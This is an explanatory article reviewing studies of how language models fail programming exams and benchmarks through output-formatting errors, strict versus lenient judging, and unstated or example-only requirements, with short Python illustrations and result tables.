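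The other program had to extract area codes from telephone numbers. It took a piece of text that began one character too early, so its results included an opening bracket. This invented number has the same problem:

```python
phone = "+1(813)555-0100"
print(phone[2:5])   # (81
print(phone[3:6])   # 813
print(phone[:3])    # +1(
```

Python counts positions from zero, and the second number in a slice marks where to stop. The autograder listed unexpected items in the result, such as `(53`, and missing ones, such as `813`. GPT-3.5 had written `[2:5]` where it needed `[3:6]`, but changed it to `[:3]`, which was also wrong. The autograder's message did not give the fix, but a programmer who noticed the bracket in `(53` could work out that the slice had to move one place to the right.

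GPT-4's formatting failures do not fit this pattern so well, because some of the messages it could not use were quite direct. In one style exercise, a checking tool complained about lines of more than 100 characters, and GPT-4 shortened them. A stricter tool then complained about lines of more than 79. One line had 81 characters because of a long string, and GPT-4 could not break the string up. Python allows a programmer to write a string in two pieces (the text here is invented):

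```python
message = ("The rainfall figures for this month "
           "are not yet complete.")
```

Python joins the pieces, so the program's behaviour stays the same. Models process text as tokens of varying length, so GPT-4 could not directly read a line's width in characters. That may be why it handled the looser limit but not a line two characters too long, though Savelka and colleagues did not test this explanation. Students could also run the style checker themselves, whereas GPT-4 saw only the autograder's messages.

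The second example comes from a table printed in a terminal. The autograder reported a missing space between a `|` character and the number after it, and GPT-4 failed to correct it. A missing space is easy to see in the output, but its cause may be hard to find in the source code. For example, `f"|{n:>4}"` pads a number with spaces on the left to a width of four characters, so it prints `|  12` for 12 but `|1234` for 1234. Writing `f"| {n:>4}"` guarantees a space. The published example does not include GPT-4's code, so its mistake may have been a different one.

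Both requirements were explicit by the time GPT-4 failed them, and a person could easily meet them. These failures are therefore stronger evidence of a real weakness in exact formatting than the exam's missing full stops, which the researchers fixed without giving the model another chance. But they are two examples, chosen because they were striking, and resubmitting sometimes helped. GPT-4 tripled its points on the printing task over 11 resubmissions and earned half the style points over 23.

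Some other failures in the course came from missing information. In the testing exercises, the feedback gave the percentage of code covered by the tests, but GPT-4 had no access to the full report that showed students which lines were still untested. One data file was too long for the prompt, but GPT-4 wrote a correct program when the researchers gave it a few sample records and the expected output.

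### After 2023

The error rates of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 2023 version of Copilot are a poor guide to current models. The working group released the exam questions and tests, so researchers could repeat the experiment with many samples per question and a low temperature. But a newer model might have seen the published questions in training, so a good result on them would prove less than it would have in 2021.

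Later tests on introductory exercises provide little evidence about formatting. In *On the Performance of Large Language Models on Introductory Programming Assignments*, Raihan, Goswami and colleagues tested GPT-4o and seven other models on 219 Python exercises from coding websites and online courses. GPT-4o passed 88.5% of problems on average across these exercises and two older benchmarks. But the researchers excluded exercises with terminal interaction and extracted the code from each reply by hand, which removed two common sources of formatting problems.

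A repeated test at the University of Tartu is closer to the 2023 course studies. For the earlier round, Lepp and Kaimre's *How Proficient Is Generative AI in an Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Course?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT-3.5 did worse than the average student and Copilot did about as well as the average student. *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (2026) reports newer chatbots' results and common mistakes on each question. On several questions, chatbots earned full marks every time. Many of the remaining mistakes concerned how the programming language works, such as the order of elements in a data structure. On a question about exceptions, DeepSeek sometimes added a print statement with the exception's text, a mistake similar to the extra output of 2021 and 2023. It averaged 1.9 out of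 2 points on that question.

In the GPT-3.5 study, Savelka and colleagues suggested that instructors could discourage students from handing whole assignments to a model by setting more tasks with intricate output formatting. After testing GPT-4, they doubted that unusual formatting demands would work for long, since the models were improving so quickly. At a 2026 workshop on assessment, described in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), one participant said that AI-resistant programming assignments were no longer possible.

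## How many failures on contest and benchmark problems are formatting failures

Researchers had only a modest number of formatting errors to study from the exams and courses of 2021 to 2023. Contest problems and public benchmarks have produced thousands of failed programs, and several research teams have sorted some of them by cause. Output format accounts for fewer than 1% of the errors in one set of contest programs, while a study of benchmark tasks that six models all failed found formatting mistakes in 37% of the tasks. Much of the gap probably comes from the judges' rules and from which failures the researchers chose to inspect.

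### How the judge changes the count

Lenient judging leads to undercounting of formatting failures. When DeepMind tested AlphaCode, its 2022 system for programming contests, the evaluators ignored capitalisation and whitespace in the output because the exact format rules were hard to extract from the problem texts. AlphaCode's selection procedure also removed many formatting errors before anyone could count them. The system could write a million programs for one problem, ran them on the examples in the problem text, and chose at most ten of those that passed. A program that left a word out of every line would normally fail an example and be discarded.

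A judge can also report failures that are not really the model's. The working group that repeated the Codex exam in 2023 ran into this on APPS, a benchmark of problems from contest and practice websites. Some correct programs failed because of line-ending characters. Windows ends a line with a carriage return and a line feed, while Linux uses a line feed alone, so two lines can look identical on screen and still differ. Other programs failed because the model had written a function where the tests expected a full program. This invented solution has that fault:

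```python
def solve():
    n = int(input())
    print(2 * n)
```

If a model's answer defines `solve()` but never calls it, Python prints nothing, and the answer fails even if its algorithm is correct. When the prompt didn't ask for a complete program, this failure is mostly evidence about the test set-up.

When Chen and colleagues tested Codex on APPS in 2021, they added one input and its expected output from the task description to each prompt as a formatting hint. They did this because most APPS problems call for a program that reads input and prints output, whereas the main tests of Codex used single functions. Without a matching run that omits the hint, the scores can't show how many formatting failures it prevented.

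*Code Generation with Small Language Models* (Souza, Gheyi and colleagues, 2025) later included such advice in its prompt, which told each model to read from standard input, print to standard output and make sure that any function it defined was run. A prompt like this may partly explain a low count of formatting failures.

Formatting failures can be hard to see even under strict judging. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) uses a judge that accepts a Python program only if it produces the exact expected output on up to three public test cases. The other verdicts are compile error, runtime error, time limit exceeded and wrong answer. If a program fails several tests, the judge records the worst verdict, and "wrong answer" is the mildest. It therefore records "time limit exceeded" for a program that omits a full stop on every test and runs too slowly on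 one of them.

### Contest programs sorted by cause

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) classified the errors that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, made on 80 problems from nine regional contests held in 2024. They left out the hardest problems and those that depended on images. Each prompt included the problem's description of the output format and a sample test.

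The judges accepted five of DeepSeek-R1's 80 C++ programs. Of the rest, 63 gave wrong answers, seven did not compile and five were too slow. Two members of a university's contest training team looked for the causes. When a program had several faults, they corrected it until the judge accepted it, then put the suspected faults back step by step to confirm which ones made it fail. This method reveals formatting mistakes even in programs whose algorithms are also wrong.

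| Kind of error | Share of all errors |
|---|---|
| Design, such as the wrong algorithm or a misunderstood requirement | 28.6% |
| Boundaries, such as edge cases and loops that stop one step early | 15.5% |
| Faulty conditions | 8.7% |
| Data types | 4.3% |
| Syntax | 4.3% |
| Input and output | 1.9% |
| Errors specific to one type of algorithm | 36.7% |

The published percentages fit a total of 161 errors. If that total is right, only three errors concerned input or output. Two were mistakes in reading the input, and one was a mismatch in output format. In the example Wei and colleagues give, the program had to predict the winner of each game in a series between Alice and Bob. It printed the results as one joined string, and the annotators marked the format as incorrect.

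Misunderstood requirements were far more common, at 10.6% of the errors, or about 17. One problem required a permutation of the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1, in which no number may repeat, but DeepSeek-R1's program filled the list with alternating ones and twos. This violated a stated requirement about the answer's content rather than its format.

A ratio of about 17 to 1 is evidence that exact strings are not a special weakness, at least for this model and these problems. It doesn't show that the model generally dropped requirements, since some of the 17 errors may have been misreadings of a complicated text. Contest problems also leave little room for formatting errors, because the answer is often one number or one word, and the text normally describes the output and shows a sample.

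In *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), annotators compared failed submissions by o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, with those of human contestants on 125 problems. Similarly, they found input and output format errors only in the human submissions. The model made 34 more errors than the humans in algorithm logic but 25 fewer in implementation logic.

The unusual number of "idleness limit exceeded" verdicts that o3-mini received could complicate this. Contest judges give this verdict to a program that sits idle, usually because it is waiting for input that never comes. In an interactive problem, the program and the judge exchange messages in turn, and both can end up waiting if the program doesn't send its output immediately or misses a step, even if the content of each message is right. If this happened here, some of these failures were closely related to format errors, and zero is too low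 a count.

Souza and colleagues also had an experienced contestant review 21 problems that Microsoft's Phi-4 14B had failed. Only one of the repairs they describe involved output formatting, and that program also contained several wrong assignments. Another failure came from a formatting error in the prompt. The software that copied the problem from the website had mishandled numbers with exponents, which changed the problem's meaning.

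### Replies without a usable program

Some submissions fail before the judge can compare outputs, because the model's reply contains no program that can run. Souza and colleagues tested five small models on 280 problems from the contest website Codeforces, with three submissions per problem. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, a much smaller relative of the model in the previous study, they labelled 35.5% of submissions "Not Answered", a category for replies such as explanations or fragments of code. A further 16.4% did not compile, so just over half of this model's submissions failed before running, compared with 24.9% that gave wrong answers.

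The prompt had explicitly told the models to deliver only Python code and to avoid explanations. But a model that returns no program has not necessarily ignored that instruction. Reasoning models work through the problem at length before answering and may reach their token limit first. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, found that Qwen3-8B, another small model, occasionally used all its tokens without writing any code.

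Larger models give such replies less often. Hadhoud and colleagues tested 19 models on 83 contest problems in three settings, where the model worked from the problem alone, from its own written explanation of a solution, or from an expert's explanation. Of the 4,731 runs, 91 produced no C++ that could compile. Judging by the average pass rates, about 3,400 runs failed, so these 91 are a little under 3% of the failures. Another 12 programs compiled but crashed without printing anything.

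The judge recorded all 91 replies as compile errors, but they fall into three groups. In some, the model declined to attempt the problem. In others, it explained the method and stopped just before the code. The rest contained a full solution in another language, such as Python, although the prompt specified C++. Only this last group clearly fits the definition of a formatting failure, because the solution may have been correct and the model had broken a stated rule about the source code.

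Most of these replies came from OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they were more frequent on the hardest contests. An expert's explanation of how to solve the problem raised the average pass rate from 23.2% to 37.7%, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still produced syntax errors, truncated code and replies that did not follow the instructions.

### The tasks that six models failed

The highest estimate comes from *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models on 865 tasks from four benchmarks. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues introduced with Codex, and MBPP consist of short Python functions. The LiveCodeBench tasks were contest problems released between January and April 2025. BigCodeBench-Hard has more practical tasks that rely on external libraries, such as processing files or forecasting sales. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama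 3.3 70B, Mistral 3.2 24B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder each wrote one solution per task.

All six models failed the same 114 tasks. The researchers read the programs and failed tests for these tasks and sorted the faults into four patterns. They call a fault a formatting mistake when the algorithm is correct but the program fails because it violates a strict input or output requirement.

| | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard |
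|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks tested | 164 | 378 | 175 | 148 |
| Tasks that all six models failed | 1 | 2 | 35 | 76 |
| Mistaken for another type of problem | 1 | 0 | 20 | 24 |
| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | 0 | 1 | 31 | 35 |
| Formatting mistake | 0 | 0 | 10 | 32 |
| Edge case mishandled | 0 | 1 | 1 | 27 |

Formatting mistakes appear in 42 of the 114 tasks, but the counts for the four patterns add up to 183, so many tasks show more than one pattern. In LiveCodeBench, all but four of the 35 tasks have a flawed algorithm, so at least six of the ten tasks with a formatting mistake also have a flawed algorithm.

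The overlap is hard to interpret because the labels apply to tasks, not individual programs. On the same task, one model may have used the right algorithm but printed the answer in the wrong form, while another formatted its output correctly but used the wrong algorithm. The table therefore can't show how many programs would have passed with only their format corrected.

The 37% figure also applies only to the 114 tasks that none of the six models solved. Across all four benchmarks, the models failed 1,344 of 5,190 attempts, and those tasks account for 684 of the failures. Sharifloo and colleagues did not classify the other 660. Tasks that every model fails are an unusual sample because they include both the hardest problems and any task whose tests require something no one could know from the prompt.

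#### The missing quotation marks

One LiveCodeBench task required its results as string literals, such as `"23"`. The models produced the digits without quotation marks. Python distinguishes the two in more than one way:

```python
print(23 == "23")   # False
print("23")         # 23
print('"23"')       # "23"
```

The number 23 is not equal to the text "23", so a function that returns the number fails a test that expects text. Quotation marks disappear when a program prints text, because they only mark where the text begins and ends in the source code. To make them appear in the output, a programmer has to write a second pair.

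The researchers' description of unquoted digits fits two different mistakes. One is returning a number instead of text, which gives the value the wrong type and could break any program that uses the function. The other is printing text without its quotation marks, which is only a mismatch of characters, though a judge that ignored case and whitespace would still reject it.

#### The skipped network addresses

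A BigCodeBench-Hard task involved going through the addresses in a computer network. By convention, the first address in a range stands for the network itself and the last one is for broadcasting to every machine. Python has a method for leaving these two out, as this invented example shows:

```python
from ipaddress import ip_network

net = ip_network("192.0.2.0/30")
print(len(list(net)))           # 4
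print(len(list(net.hosts())))   # 2
```

Claude Sonnet 4 followed the convention and skipped both addresses. Llama went through every address, as the prompt literally requested, and passed. Because one model solved this task, it is not among the 114.

Claude's choice would be sensible in many real programs, but the request plainly asked for different behaviour. A similar substitution explains the one HumanEval task that all six models failed. The function had to check whether a string of square brackets contains a properly nested pair, but the models treated this as the familiar exercise of checking for balanced brackets. Their programs returned "true" as soon as they seemed to detect nesting. Such a program can wrongly accept `[[]`, whose outer bracket never closes.

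Copilot had made the same sort of mistake in 2022 when it rotated the rows of a grid instead of shifting them. Sharifloo and colleagues describe a bias toward familiar types of problem, which can lead a model to overlook details in the prompt. This bias could explain both why a model prints a line in its usual style and why it solves the usual version of a problem. The study gives examples of both but does not test whether they have a common cause.

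### Whether the tests are at fault

Sharifloo and colleagues attribute some of the formatting mistakes to defects in the benchmarks. They write that many BigCodeBench-Hard prompts left out details that the tests required. For example, some tasks involved writing a CSV file (a table stored as plain text), and the models sometimes chose column names that differed from those in the tests. A program could pass only if it happened to guess the missing details or was flexible enough to handle different expectations.

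Their data give this reply some support. On LiveCodeBench, models failed more often when the reference solution was longer and more complex, and a single measure of complexity explained up to 32% of the variation in failures. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the best measures explained about 15%, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Hidden expectations would produce this weaker relationship, because a simple program can fail to meet them as easily as a complicated one. Unfamiliar libraries might produce it too.

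Llama did worst on HumanEval and MBPP and second worst on LiveCodeBench, but it had the fewest failures on BigCodeBench-Hard, with 101 to Claude's 109. Of the fifteen BigCodeBench-Hard tasks that only one model solved, Llama solved eight. The researchers found that it often succeeded by reading the prompt simply or literally, while stronger models added reasonable assumptions that didn't match the tests. Llama's lead is small, but a benchmark that measured only programming skill probably wouldn't put it ahead of Claude.

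The reply does not explain every formatting failure. In the network task, the prompt and the test agreed, and a model that followed the prompt passed. The ten formatting mistakes in LiveCodeBench are also harder to blame on missing information, because contest problems usually describe the output in detail and include a sample. Even if the tests were at fault for all 32 formatting mistakes in BigCodeBench-Hard, those ten would remain, in 9% of the 114 tasks.

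Some of the other labels may have the same defect. One task required a program to convert the files in a folder to CSV, and every model failed a test in which some files were in subfolders. The researchers classed this as a mishandled edge case. If the prompt did not mention subfolders, the models were guessing about behaviour just as they guessed about column names. Incomplete prompts would then inflate the counts of both formatting and behaviour failures, and removing only the doubtful formatting failures would unfairly make models look better at format than at behaviour.

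Sharifloo and colleagues do not report how many of the 32 mistakes came from incomplete prompts. Researchers could find out by adding the missing detail to each prompt and rerunning the same models, as they have done in experiments on unstated requirements.

### Valid answers that score zero

*The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026), a mathematics benchmark from September 2026, shows why the choice between strict and lenient scoring matters. Models had to construct mathematical objects, such as the largest possible network in which each point has at most four neighbours and no two points are more than five steps apart. Software checks each object and divides its size by the size of the best published construction or a baseline. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra submitted a network of 203 points and scored 0.56, because the record is 364.

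Every prompt specifies the form of the answer, and an invalid response scores zero. Suppose a task requires a set of codewords written as strings of digits, such as `"0121"`, and a model returns them as arrays of integers, such as `[0, 1, 2, 1]`. The mathematics is the same, and a person could easily convert one form to the other. But if the checking software accepts only strings, the whole answer scores zero, just as it would if it broke the mathematical conditions.

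A response can score zero for several reasons. At high reasoning effort, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave valid answers to about 36 of the 69 problems and ran out of tokens on another 32. That leaves about one response in which either the form or the mathematics could have been wrong, so formatting contributed almost nothing to this model's low score.

GPT-6 Astra gave 69 valid answers out of 69 at high effort without tools. A valid answer must meet both the formatting and the mathematical requirements, so the model made no disqualifying formatting errors, even though the tasks called for edge lists, matrices and other complicated formats. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna gave 47 valid answers, and 66 when it could run code and search the web. Running code lets a model check its answer before submitting it, but the improvement may also have come from better mathematics.

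Without tools, Luna averaged 0.35 when every invalid response was scored as zero, and about 0.51 over its 47 valid answers alone. The lower average is the better guide for someone who passes a model's answers straight to another program, because an answer the program can't read is useless there. The higher average measures the quality of Luna's valid constructions, but it overstates the model's performance because it leaves out the problems Luna had the most trouble with.

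Truly lenient scoring would convert misformatted answers to the required form and then check them. This measures whether the model solved the problem, and suits a user who can repair the format by hand or with a short script. It works only where the conversion can't change the content. Turning an array of digits into a string is safe, but ignoring the spaces in the 2021 exam's triangle could change the answer. When researchers publish both the strict and the lenient score for the same answers, the difference is what the model lost to formatting alone.

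## Requirements shown by example or left unstated

When a strict checker gives a misformatted answer zero, the meaning of that zero depends on whether the prompt described the format.

Suppose that a model has to remove the duplicates from a list, and that the tests expect the result in ascending order. The prompt might handle the order in one of these ways:

- **Stated:** the prompt asks for the result in ascending order.
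- **Inferable:** the prompt mentions only the duplicates, but adds that `[3, 1, 3, 2]` should become `[1, 2, 3]`.
- **Unknowable:** the prompt mentions only the duplicates, and the order appears nowhere except in the hidden tests.

An unsorted result is clearly a failure to follow instructions only if the prompt stated the order. If the prompt gave no way to know the order, a program that keeps the values in their original order meets every requirement in the prompt. If the order had to be inferred from an example, the result is harder to judge, because more than one rule can fit an example. For instance, removing duplicates from `[3, 1, 3, 2]` gives `[1, 2, 3]` whether the rule is "sort in ascending order" or "put the rarest values first".

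### A stated requirement with too little effect

Small models sometimes ignore a requirement that has visibly affected their output. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IntentCoding*, describe a case in which DeepSeek-Coder had to decide whether a number is the sum of exactly four positive even numbers. Its program rejected odd totals, so the word "even" had some influence. It then tried every combination of four numbers with loops that began like this:

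```python
for i in range(1, n):
```

These loops include odd numbers, so the program accepts 4 (1 + 1 + 1 + 1), which the prompt gives as an example of a number to reject. Writing `range(2, n, 2)` would have restricted the loops to even numbers.

The researchers compared the model's scores for the first number inside `range` with and without access to the task description. The description raised the score of `2` from 0.242 to 0.359 and lowered the score of `1` from 0.419 to 0.407. The model always chose the highest-scoring token, so it still wrote `1`. The requirement shifted the scores toward the correct token, `2`, but not enough to overcome the model's usual way of starting a loop.

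If this happens often, strengthening the description's influence should improve the code without further training. The researchers tried this by adding a multiple of the difference between the two sets of scores at each step. DeepSeek-Coder's pass rate on HumanEval rose from 48.2% to 59.8%. Some of the gain came from beam search, which keeps several partial programs as candidates and reached 51.8% by itself. For Qwen2.5-Coder, beam search alone scored 70.1%, higher than the new method's 65.2%. Weak influence from the prompt seems to explain some of the errors in these models, which are small and old by current standards.

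### Choosing a rule from examples

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, tested whether models adopt a rule that appears only in examples. They wrote 20 short task descriptions, each compatible with two rules. One description asks for the removal of duplicates and doesn't mention order, so both of these functions satisfy it (the code is invented):

```python
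def first_seen(data):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(data))

def ascending(data):
    return sorted(set(data))
```

For `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, `first_seen` returns `[3, 1, 2]` and `ascending` returns `[1, 2, 3]`. Showing either result in the prompt is enough to specify the order. An example that uses `[1, 1, 2]` would not be enough, because both functions return `[1, 2]`.

The researchers gave each model two prompts with the same description and the same three inputs, and changed only the expected outputs. They counted a switch as successful if both programs followed their respective rules on new inputs. For `[4, 2, 4, 1]`, one program had to return `[4, 2, 1]` and the other `[1, 2, 4]`. Other descriptions left open, for example, whether positions start at zero or one, or which of two tied values to choose. Six sets of inputs per description gave 120 pairs of prompts, and each model received every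 pair three times. In a separate run, they stated each rule in words to check whether the model could write the program at all.

| Model | Rule A from examples | Rule B from examples | Rule A in words | Rule B in words | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 73.9% | 21.1% | 84.4% | 65.0% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 65.3% | 31.7% | 68.9% | 43.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 32.5% | 100% | 88.6% | 24.2% |
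| Qwen3.6-27B | 92.5% | 66.9% | 100% | 100% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.6% | 70.3% | 100% | 100% | 65.8% |

Rule A was usually the models' default. Without examples, Qwen3.8-27B followed rule A 81% of the time and rule B 15%. The results for rule B are therefore the better test of whether examples can change what a model writes.

Qwen3.8-27B followed rule B in 21% of cases when it saw only the inputs, in 70% when it also saw the outputs, and in every case when the prompt stated the rule in words. Inability to write the required program therefore can't explain the roughly 30% of cases in which the model broke the rule despite seeing outputs that followed it. Inability explains more of DeepSeek-Coder's failures, since that model followed rule B less than half the time even when the prompt stated it.

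Running the programs on the examples in the prompt would have exposed many of the failures. When the examples showed rule B, 65% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs still followed rule A, even though the two rules give different results for every input in the prompt. The models could not run code in this study, and the researchers had switched off the reasoning mode of the newer Qwen models. An agent that tests its code might do much better.

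The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were only 20 descriptions. Qwen3.8-27B switched every time on nine of them and never on three, and the 95% confidence interval for its overall rate is 47.5% to 83.1%. Still, the gap between examples and words suggests another possible reason for failures like Codex's on the 2021 triangle, where only the examples showed the spaces.

### How much correct examples help

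The same team measured the value of examples on 710 ordinary benchmark tasks. They removed any examples from the descriptions and then prepared four prompts for each task: the description alone, the description with sample inputs, the same inputs with correct outputs, and the same inputs with wrong outputs. They left the sample inputs out of the final tests, so a model could not pass by copying the answers. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with more tests. These are the pass rates for Qwen3.8-27B:

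| Benchmark | Description alone | Inputs only | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89.6% | 91.1% | 94.3% | 64.3% |
| MBPP+ | 70.9% | 74.5% | 79.5% | 47.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.1% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 43.4% |

On MBPP+, giving correct outputs along with the inputs added 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points over inputs alone, and the gain was clear for all five models. On HumanEval+, the gain was clear only for Qwen3.8-27B. On LiveCodeBench, it wasn't clear for any model, perhaps because detailed contest descriptions leave less for an example to add.

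Qwen3.8-27B scored about 30 points lower on the first two benchmarks when the example outputs were wrong than when they were correct. The model evidently used the outputs. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a prompt whose examples contradict its description has no single right answer, and a person might also trust the examples.

Liang and colleagues then tested whether the tests that catch the most mistakes also make the best examples. For 180 tasks, they chose one set of three tests that detected many faulty programs and another that detected few. On a fresh collection of faulty programs, the strong sets detected 92.3% and the weak ones 62.0%. But the models wrote about equally good code with either set, with differences between −0.6 and +1.1 points that could all be due to chance. Nearly all the faulty programs were correct solutions with one small edit, such as a changed comparison,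 so the strong tests may have targeted mistakes that models seldom make. Examples did help Qwen3.8-27B, which rose from 76.1% with none to 82.8% with the strong set.

### Removing requirements from the prompt

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) deleted requirements from prompts and measured which behaviours disappeared. They wrote a full description for each of 49 HumanEval+ problems, cut some of the constraints and turned each cut constraint into a hidden test. A separate "stated test" checked only what the shortened prompt still asked for. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 wrote five programs per problem at temperature 1.

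| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the stated test | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Of these, failed at least one hidden test (average per problem) | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| Failed the first removed constraint | 42.9% | 44.1% |
| Failed the second, where there was one | 28.9% | 34.7% |
| Failed the third, where there was one | 15.4% | 21.5% |

One problem originally asked for the sorted unique elements of a list, but the shortened prompt asked only for the unique elements. Every program from either model that passed the stated test failed the hidden test for ascending order. For `[-2, 0, 5, 3, 5, 0, 3]`, the hidden test expects `[-2, 0, 3, 5]`, but a program that keeps the original order returns `[-2, 0, 5, 3]`.

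The required output order couldn't be determined from this problem. In the stated test, `[-2, 4, 4, 6, 6]` becomes `[-2, 4, 6]`, and because the input is already sorted, the result fits both sorted order and the input's original order. The models may not have seen this test. The paper describes a prompt that includes it, but the template in the appendix contains only the shortened request.

Another problem had the same constraint removed, and all ten programs met it anyway. The task was to return the prime factors of a number, and the standard method finds the smallest factors first:

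```python
def solution(n):
    factors = []
    d = 2
    while n > 1:
        while n % d == 0:
            factors.append(d)
            n = n // d
        d = d + 1
    return factors
```

For 15, this returns `[3, 5]` whether or not the programmer thought about order. A program can therefore satisfy an unstated requirement by accident, so passing a hidden test is weak evidence that the model inferred what the user wanted.

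Some of the other removed constraints were too odd for any programmer to guess. One function had to swap upper and lower case, but return the text reversed if it contained no letters, so that `1234` became `4321`. Another had to sort a list in ascending or descending order depending on whether the sum of its first and last elements was odd or even. All the programs missed both rules.

The overall rates of 54.5% and 63.5% are therefore weak evidence of how careful the models were, because they depend on which constraints the researchers chose to delete and on one person's judgement of the intended behaviour. The researchers also did not run the models on the full prompts, which would have shown how many constraints the models could meet when the prompt stated them. The experiment does show that a program can pass every test a user thought to write and still not do what the user had in mind.

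### Repeated samples can share a wrong guess

A user who gave one of the models in *DevIntent* the same problem five times would usually have received the same interpretation each time. On 45 of 47 problems for Claude and 42 of 46 for GPT-4.1, the programs that passed the stated test either all met the hidden constraints or all broke at least one.

Richter and Papadakis (2026) found this pattern on a larger scale in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. They sampled ten programs for each task and counted the tasks on which all ten behaved alike and were wrong. This happened on 10% to 16% of tasks with the original MBPP descriptions, depending on the model, and on 23% to 55% with descriptions that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

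One original MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten programs that consistently returned the largest number, but the tests checked for the largest integer. For the invented list `[3, 7.5, "a"]`, the programs would return 7.5 instead of 3. A user could not tell from the programs that the task had another possible reading.

When a prompt doesn't explicitly state a formatting requirement, resampling can show that a failure recurs but not necessarily why. If every new sample omits the same full stop, the model may have a persistent weakness, or its output may reflect a reasonable reading of a prompt that never mentioned the full stop.

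Vague wording hurt performance less where the prompt also contained examples. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's single-attempt pass rate by 36 points on ambiguous MBPP tasks, but by five on HumanEval, whose descriptions include sample inputs and outputs. The comparison is rough because different researchers produced the two sets of vague descriptions.

### Whether the model should have asked or inferred

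A competent programmer looks beyond the literal request. If the order of a list is unclear, the programmer can ask the client or check how the rest of the software uses the list. On this view, a model is still at fault for a bad guess when the prompt is incomplete.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, defend a version of this view. In their main example, an online checkout keeps timing out and the user asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so a plain retry would charge customers twice. The user doesn't mention double charging, but an agent that reads the logs can work out that the module must prevent it.

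Users often seem to leave requirements unstated. In 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents, researchers found that 56% of the initial requests left out something the project needed. The agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

They also built 64 tasks, each with five requirements that could be found in the project's code or records, or by running it. The opening request covered at most two of the five. Eight frontier models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with this request than with a full specification. The models scored 16 to 34 points higher when told to treat the request as evidence than when told to carry it out literally. The project and the opening request were the same in both cases, so the models could have found many of the requirements they missed. Agents that failed often did not open the record that would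 have shown what was required, or fixed only the case the user had reported and missed the rule behind it.

This is good evidence that agents should look harder for requirements that have left traces in a project. It doesn't apply to a rule like the reversal of `1234`, which leaves no trace. Inferring requirements is also risky, as when Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two network addresses despite instructions in the prompt to include them.

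#### Asking the client

If nothing available to the model indicates a requirement, the model has to ask about it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and gave models an incomplete request for each job. A second model played the client and answered questions before the coding began. A job counted as complete only if the software passed every test.

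| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request only | 6% | 5% |
| Request and answers to the model's questions | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's failures in the first row came mostly from missing information, since full requirements raised its score by 69 points. Much of the missing information was probably about form. The models were told to ask how to start the software and what inputs and outputs it should have, and a program that gets these details wrong can fail even if it does its main job. GPT-5.6 Luna still failed 25% of the jobs with full requirements, and those failures are better evidence of a weakness in the model. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that could ask questions, completing 67% of the jobs.

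Li and colleagues also quizzed the models on 512 individual requirements after the conversation with the client. For 6.1% to 7.8% of the requirements, depending on the model, the answer was correct but the code failed the matching tests. Since the model could explain what the client wanted, those failures came from writing the code or from losing track of the requirement along the way.

In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted details from 419 contest problems and let six models ask questions before coding. Output format, such as whether to print each answer on its own line, was among the most common kinds of missing detail. Extra reasoning improved the models' code but hardly helped them notice the missing details they needed to ask about.

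Some systems generate several programs and ask a question only when the programs disagree. In a simulation by Richter and Papadakis, this raised GPT-4.1-mini's pass rate on ambiguous MBPP tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%, still 24.5 points below its pass rate with the original descriptions. On 23% of the tasks, all the programs shared the same wrong reading, so the system didn't ask a question. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) reports that writing a requirements document before the code can still help when nobody is available to answer.

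Models are better at guessing some kinds of requirement than others. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, left requirements out of prompts for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. The models reliably met 41.1% of the missing requirements. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, but only 22.9% for those that apply under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather. The format requirements were widely shared conventions, such as opening with a summary, so the higher figure is consistent with the missing full stops in the exams, where a full stop at the end of one printed line was one teacher's choice. The conditional requirements are more like the empty list in the Rainfall problem, which matters only for unusual input.

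Whether a model asks about or infers an unstated requirement depends on its judgement about gaps in the request. A model could be poor at noticing these gaps and still follow every instruction it receives, so counting missed gaps together with broken instructions would exaggerate how often models drop requirements. It is still reasonable to expect models to ask or infer, and a bad guess can harm a user as much as a broken instruction.

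### Listing the assumptions

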